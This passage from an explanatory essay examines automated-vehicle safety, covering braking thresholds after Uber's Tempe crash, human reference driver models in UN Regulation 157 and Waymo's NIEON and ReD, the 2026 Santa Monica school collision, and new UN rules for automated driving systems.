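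The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated how that braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber told investigators that the new version would have started controlled braking more than 4 s before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Braking at about 2.6 m/s² from that point would have been enough to avoid the collision.

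### The cost of needless braking

Uber held back the brakes because it worried about false alarms. If F is the cost of braking for nothing and M the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard, braking is worthwhile when the probability of a real hazard exceeds

F / (F + M).

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the vehicle should brake at any probability above 0.1%. But at that threshold, as many as 999 of 1,000 emergency stops could be needless, and a vehicle that made many doubtful detections would be dangerous to drive behind. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB's figures do not show how many of these 25 followed needless braking.

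NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 after two reports that motorcycles had run into its vehicles after they braked suddenly, according to The Washington Times (2024). Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking, and NHTSA later closed the investigation, as the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026).

Hard braking can also injure people inside the car. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch published an analysis of injury reports to the US workplace-safety agency. It found that sudden braking and swerving had injured Waymo and Zoox test drivers at least 24 times in 2024 and 2025, causing whiplash, sprains and other injuries (summarised in Richman, 2026, *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*). Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyotas were still braking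 too hard in July 2026, including for things the system had detected incorrectly. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Waymo's contractor Transdev reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking, and one driver could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event.

These counts cannot be converted into a false-alarm rate because some of the braking may well have been right. One Waymo test driver, for example, needed 175 days off after the car braked hard for children in its path. Gizmodo also notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the increase does not show that braking became more dangerous per mile. The reports do show that F can be more than a few seconds of lost time.

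A false alarm does more harm the harder the car brakes. In Tempe, braking at 2 m/s² from 5.2 s before impact would have been enough to avoid the collision, and braking that gently for a harmless object would have been a minor nuisance. A vehicle can therefore brake gently on weak evidence and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger or time is running out. Uber's rule in effect did the opposite, because it made the system delay braking the longest when there was the least time left.

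### How accurate must the model be?

A better prediction helps only if it changes what the vehicle does. In Tempe, a very crude model would have been enough. Given an unbroken record of the woman's positions, a model that assumed she would keep walking at the same speed would have predicted, well over 1.2 s before impact, that she would enter the car's lane. Braking was the right response whether she froze or ran, so the planner did not need to predict her reaction.

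For the oncoming car, the penalties in the table determine how accurate the prediction must be. Let q be the probability that the driver keeps coming.

| Value of q | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | Carry on |
| 0.05% to 71% | Brake for 1 s, then decide |
| Above 71% | Move onto the shoulder now |

A predictor that gives a probability of 50% when the true value is 10% makes a large error, but the vehicle still responds correctly. If the predictor gives 0.01% when the true value is 1%, the error is less than one percentage point, but the vehicle continues towards a possible head-on collision. The average scores used to rank predictors would penalise the first error far more than the second.

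Zheng and colleagues use 95% as an illustrative threshold for treating another driver's intention as settled. In this example, treating a 95% chance of returning as certain would mean accepting an expected loss of 500 to avoid a loss of 5. The real risk is smaller if the vehicle keeps checking and can still change its plan, but a suitable threshold depends on how harmful a mistake would be and how long the vehicle has to correct it.

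Predictions must be more accurate when the right manoeuvre depends on the person's choice and there is no time to wait. For example, a vehicle that has to swerve 0.8 s before contact must predict which side will be free. Zheng and colleagues point out that planners that model the encounter as a game are also sensitive to errors in the goals assigned to the other driver.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how accurate a human model must be to improve decisions in real near-crashes. Even checking the model is difficult when the probabilities are small. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 2,000 drivers in the oncoming car's position keep coming, a developer would need about 6,000 recorded cases in which every driver returned.

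## Can a model of a careful driver set the standard for automation?

No vehicle can avoid every collision, so regulators need a way to decide which ones an automated vehicle should have avoided. In Europe, UN Regulation 157 sets a standard for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and do all the driving while switched on. Such a system must be at least as good at minimising risk as "a competent and careful human driver", as Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman explain in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024).

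That phrase contains no speeds or response times, so an annex to the regulation adds two reference driver models. The models apply to three kinds of conflict: cut-ins, where a car from the next lane moves in close ahead; cut-outs, where the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower or stationary one; and braking by the car ahead.

An engineer simulates the conflict with the model driver in the automated vehicle's place. If the model driver avoids the collision, a human could have prevented it, and the automated vehicle should prevent it too. Otherwise, the collision counts as unpreventable. The models only provide guidance on which collisions are preventable, but errors in them still matter. If a model reacts too slowly, collisions that people avoid count as unpreventable, and if it reacts too early, the automated vehicle has to avoid collisions that no careful driver could.

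### The two models in Regulation 157

Olleja and colleagues trace the first model to a safety framework from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. The model relies on fixed thresholds.

1. The other car can wander up to 0.375 m to either side of its lane centre without any response.
2. Once the car leaves that zone, the model driver takes 0.4 s to perceive the risk and another 0.75 s to get ready to brake.
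3. The model driver then brakes as soon as the TTC is below 2 s.
4. Braking reaches 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 s and stays there.

The 2 s threshold leaves enough room in most cut-ins. A car closing at 10 m/s needs 9.5 m to lose that speed with this braking, and at a TTC of 2 s it has 20 m. The fixed delay of 1.15 s is a bigger problem. If both cars are 1.8 m wide and start in the middle of 3.5 m lanes, the model driver is ready to brake 1.5 s before a car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s enters the driver's path. At 1.5 m/s, the other car enters the path 0.3 s before the driver is ready.

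The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the other car's movement and checks whether the two paths will conflict. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. One value measures how far the situation departs from careful driving. The model driver's braking rises in proportion to this value, up to a comfortable 4 m/s², so a value of 0.5 gives 2 m/s². Another value measures how close a collision is, and when it is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

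Both model drivers can only brake. If a driver could avoid a collision only by steering, either model would classify it as unpreventable.

### Replaying 38 near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues found no earlier test of these models in real emergencies, so they ran one with cut-ins from SHRP2, the American naturalistic driving study. They started with 685 events, 209 of which an earlier project had reviewed. The earlier reviewers and Olleja's team excluded events in which the driver steered or was distracted, the danger was slight, or the video was too poor to use, which left 38 near-crashes.

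The researchers reconstructed the other car's path by hand from the video. They then removed the human driver's response, so that driver's car kept a constant speed until the model driver braked. The other car repeated its recorded movement whatever happened behind it.

| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
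| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Without any response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision, so the threshold model failed in 3 of the 24 events that needed a response. In all three, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, as one would expect given the model's fixed delay. The fuzzy model avoided all three collisions, so the regulation's two models lead to opposite conclusions about whether a human could have prevented them.

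Excluding drivers who crashed did little to make the comparison unfair to the model, since only 3 of the original 685 events were crashes. The half-second lag is less certain. The researchers timed the human response from the moment the car's deceleration reached 0.2 m/s², and lifting off the accelerator can slow a car that much, so part of the lag may be the time the human driver's foot took to reach the brake. The three collisions don't depend on how the response was timed.

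It is harder to say whether the fuzzy model brakes too early. Two-thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues believe that the sample represents average or slightly less safe drivers better than careful ones. If so, a careful driver should have braked sooner than these people did, and the model's lead of 0.7 s is not necessarily a mistake. The extreme cases are better evidence of braking too early. In five events, the fuzzy model braked more than 2 s before the human, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues also cite a study of everyday German motorway traffic in which the model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line.

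Such early braking can make the standard too strict. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly, as cars do, and two seconds later swerves across. A model driver who braked at the drift would avoid the collision, so it counts as preventable, although a careful person would have had no reason to react until the swerve. If a manufacturer copied this behaviour to pass the test, its cars would brake in front of other drivers for no visible reason.

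Olleja and colleagues recommend that reference models include a measure of urgency, such as the other car's sideways speed, and be tested on both near-crashes and crashes. They also argue that a model has to match both when careful drivers brake and whether they crash. They suggest considering Waymo's surprise-based reference driver for future benchmarks.

### Waymo's always attentive driver

Waymo calls that reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Its response time comes from Engström and colleagues' model, in which the response time starts when something surprising happens and increases with the time the conflict takes to become obvious. A second model simulates its braking or swerving. NIEON is never sleepy or drunk and always looks through the windscreen at the path ahead. Waymo acknowledges in *Benchmarking AV Safety* that no real driver is always this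 attentive.

For a conflict that becomes obvious immediately, NIEON responds after 0.63 s, about half the delay in the threshold model. The two delays are equal when the conflict takes 1.1 s to become obvious, and NIEON is slower when it takes longer. The comparison is rough because NIEON's delay starts at the surprise, while the threshold model's starts when a car leaves its wandering zone.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used NIEON in the reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. They simulated 16 conflicts in which another road user acted dangerously and either Waymo's system or NIEON had to respond.

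| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made another five collisions less severe and did not improve the last one. The difference of two prevented collisions could easily be due to chance. The injury figures are more informative. Waymo's system left 7% of the injury risk, compared with 16% for NIEON, and Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's system did better in every simulated event. That consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out an error in the reference driver, because if NIEON responds too slowly, it will do too badly in all 16 conflicts.

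The company gave the same figures in *Benchmarking AV Safety*, a year after its 2021 study of the Chandler crashes. The figures probably describe its software from that time rather than its current software.

The 16 conflicts also leave out part of what the system did well. In the 2021 study, it prevented 32 of the 36 crashes in which it was the responder and nobody hit it from behind. According to Waymo, it avoided more than half of the avoidable crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. These figures would be consistent with it avoiding 20 crashes in this way and 12 of the remaining 16 by an emergency response. Scanlon and colleagues call the first kind of response conflict avoidance and the second collision avoidance, and NIEON measures only collision avoidance.

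### What ReD adds as a benchmark

NIEON needs people to mark when the surprise begins in each event. Its successor ReD, an active inference model by Schumann and colleagues, calculates the surprise itself and chooses between braking and steering. Waymo says this makes the benchmark fully automatic, so it could run on thousands of scenarios. The change also removes a human judgement that could favour the company, since marking the surprise later makes the reference driver respond later.

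However, ReD's behaviour varies between runs, so unlike with a deterministic model, someone has to decide how many runs must avoid a collision for it to count as preventable. If the rule is "more than half", the collision in the medium variant of Johnson and colleagues' oncoming-car experiment counts as unpreventable because ReD usually crashed, even though three of the human participants escaped.

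Waymo describes ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, but Schumann and colleagues tuned it to the results of ordinary simulator participants who had not been selected for their care or skill. The model is better than the average driver mainly because it is never distracted. It usually crashes in situations where ordinary attentive people usually crash, so an automated vehicle could match it and still crash often in those situations.

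Waymo also says that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. The published collision tests don't show this, because the simulated driver prefers to keep its starting speed. Whether a careful driver would have been going that fast is a separate question, which became a public issue in January 2026.

### The Santa Monica collision

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the NTSB's preliminary account of a collision in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. An empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at a primary school and turned into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right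 headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

Waymo says its car was travelling at under 6 mph at contact and that a modelled attentive driver would have been travelling at about 14 mph. If both brake at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the Waymo needs 3.2 m to slow to 6 mph, and the driver brakes for only the last 1.2 m of that distance. The driver therefore starts braking about 0.26 s later than the Waymo. Starting 0.1 s sooner would lower the driver's impact speed to 12 mph, and starting 0.1 s later would raise it to 16 mph. Attentive people's response times vary by more than 0.1 s, so Waymo should have given a range for the 14 mph figure.

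The claim that an attentive driver at 17 mph would also have hit the girl is better supported. She came from the car's left and had almost cleared its path when it hit her. A driver who braked later than the Waymo would have arrived about 0.2 s earlier, when she was still in front of the car. To avoid her at that speed, a driver would have had to brake sooner than the Waymo did, or swerve.

### Was 17 mph careful?

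NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the American road-safety regulator's investigation on 28 January, notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The regulator wants to know whether the car showed appropriate caution in that setting before the child appeared, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

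The speed limit where the collision happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. The car could have obeyed both limits, since speeding up gently at 0.7 m/s² from the end of the zone would have brought it to 17 mph by the time it braked. The table shows how much the speed mattered. It assumes that the car brakes at 8 m/s² and is in the same place when the girl appears, and that the girl is at the point where the Waymo hit her.

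| Speed before braking | Impact if the car brakes when the Waymo did | Impact if a driver brakes 0.26 s later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | None | None |
| 15 mph | None | 11 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |

By this estimate, a driver with ordinary reactions passing the queue at less than 12 mph would have stopped in time. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, likewise argues in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adapted to the chaos of the school run, or taken another route, and never needed a panic stop. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects more generally to companies calling a crash unavoidable when they consider only the last moments before it.

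In its defence, Waymo could point to the last row of the table, where a driver with ordinary reactions travelling at the 25 mph limit would have hit her at almost full speed. The Waymo therefore did better than a driver at the limit would have, but worse than one who had slowed to 10 mph. Waymo's 14 mph figure doesn't apply to either of these drivers.

To find out which of these drivers is the careful one, researchers would have to measure how fast people pass that queue at drop-off time. Even then, the average driver might not be careful enough. A planner like Nyberg and colleagues' would choose its speed based on whether it could stop for someone still hidden from view, regardless of what other drivers do. But applying this rule to every gap between parked cars could slow city traffic almost to walking pace.

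A benchmark that starts when the conflict does can also rank two drivers wrongly, because it ignores how often each gets into conflicts. Suppose that over a million miles, a careful human gets into 10 conflicts and crashes in 20% of them, while an automated vehicle gets into 30 and crashes in 10%. The benchmark would rank the automated vehicle higher, even though it had 3 crashes and the human had 2. This omission can also make an automated system look less safe than it is, as it did in Chandler, where the comparison with NIEON left out the crashes that Waymo's system had avoided by driving cautiously.

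Some dangerous driving involves no conflict. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a software update had stopped them from passing school buses with flashing red lights (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). A model of emergency responses cannot detect this fault when no child is crossing, because the car has nobody to respond to.

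Neither agency seems to have announced a conclusion about Santa Monica by early December 2026, and the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. NHTSA asked Waymo how it maps school zones, how often its cars drive through them and how they recognise groups of children, but the answers are blacked out in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has footage from the car and from a school camera, so at least its investigators can check the inputs behind the 14 mph figure.

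### The global rules of 2026

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two sets of rules that go far beyond lane keeping on motorways. UN Regulation 185 sets the terms for approving cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). Global Technical Regulation 26 contains matching requirements for countries that work under a different treaty. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the European Union, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States support the rules.

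The central principle of the draft global regulation, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must support this with simulation, track tests and road trials, run an audited safety management system, and monitor its vehicles after they go on sale.

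Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Governments have six months to object, according to a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to apply about a month after the vote.

The draft guidance on the two regulations takes a different approach from Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British government proposal from May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. A later revision, summarised under the same title, describes this driver as a general concept that does not depend on any technology. Manufacturers may compare their system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly, or combine approaches, and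 authorities should not presume that any single approach is better. Manufacturers that use data on human drivers must select and interpret the data appropriately and allow for differences between countries.

This avoids repeating the problem with Regulation 157, where two poorly tested models became official. It also allows a manufacturer to address both parts of the Santa Monica question, using a reference driver for the emergency response and a behaviour-based argument for the speed beforehand. But the summary doesn't require manufacturers to combine the two approaches, and a manufacturer might choose only the one that best suits its system. The approval authority would then have to recognise what is missing. Much will depend on how strictly authorities examine the explanations, which they are still working out. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a working party sent the full guidance to the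 World Forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026, and a series of workshops on applying the rules began in October.

One proposal in those discussions would measure how a system drives before anything goes wrong. The European Commission presented safety indicators such as following distance, tested on SHRP2 data. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, one can tell which is the crash from following distance about 88% of the time. That makes the indicator useful for finding dangerous moments in a fleet's records, but doesn't yet show that it can identify careless driving in advance, because vehicles about to collide are close together however carefully either driver had behaved.

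In the United States, NHTSA has begun updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It is taking comments until July 2027, and the possible topics include how an automated driving system should behave and how developers should test it.

### Who chooses the driver?

Waymo built NIEON and helped to build ReD, and it uses both to assess its own cars. A company in that position can influence the result through many small choices, such as which conflicts to simulate or how hard the reference driver brakes. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo published the favourable comparison within days but released neither the calculation nor the video.

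Yet official models are not necessarily more independent or better founded. The threshold model also comes from the car industry, and Olleja and colleagues found that Regulation 157 gives no source or reason for its parameter values. Waymo has at least published its methods in scientific journals, and university researchers co-authored the work on ReD. The company also says it is working with regulators and standards bodies to agree on such models. But ReD's code is licensed only for non-commercial use, so a competitor could not simply adopt it for its own approval tests.

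Independent tests would do more to settle this than a change of ownership. Olleja and colleagues' procedure works for any reference driver, so researchers could run NIEON and ReD on the same 38 cut-ins to see whether they match the human drivers more closely than the official models do. That study also had industry funding, including from Volvo Cars, but other researchers can license the database its events come from.

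Testing cannot determine which human the model should represent. The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a standard based on that average would be easy to meet. NIEON represents a driver without these failings but with average timing, because its response times come from a line fitted through the responses of attentive drivers. Roughly half of such drivers would respond sooner in the same conflict, so an ADS that only just matches NIEON is no faster than an ordinary attentive driver.

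Regulators could set a stricter standard, such as the response time that only the quickest tenth of attentive drivers achieve. If they also required the best choice of manoeuvre and the most cautious speed, the modelled driver would resemble no real human. It may be reasonable to require that of a machine, but "a competent and careful human driver" would not have avoided a collision that only this modelled driver could prevent. A very strict standard could also keep a system off the road even though it would crash less often than the people it replaces.

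Carefulness is harder to model than competence. Researchers can measure response times and braking in a simulator or take them from recordings of emergencies, and all the reference drivers described here are built from such measurements. But careful drivers show their care mostly by preventing conflicts, and a database of near-crashes doesn't include the conflicts they prevented.
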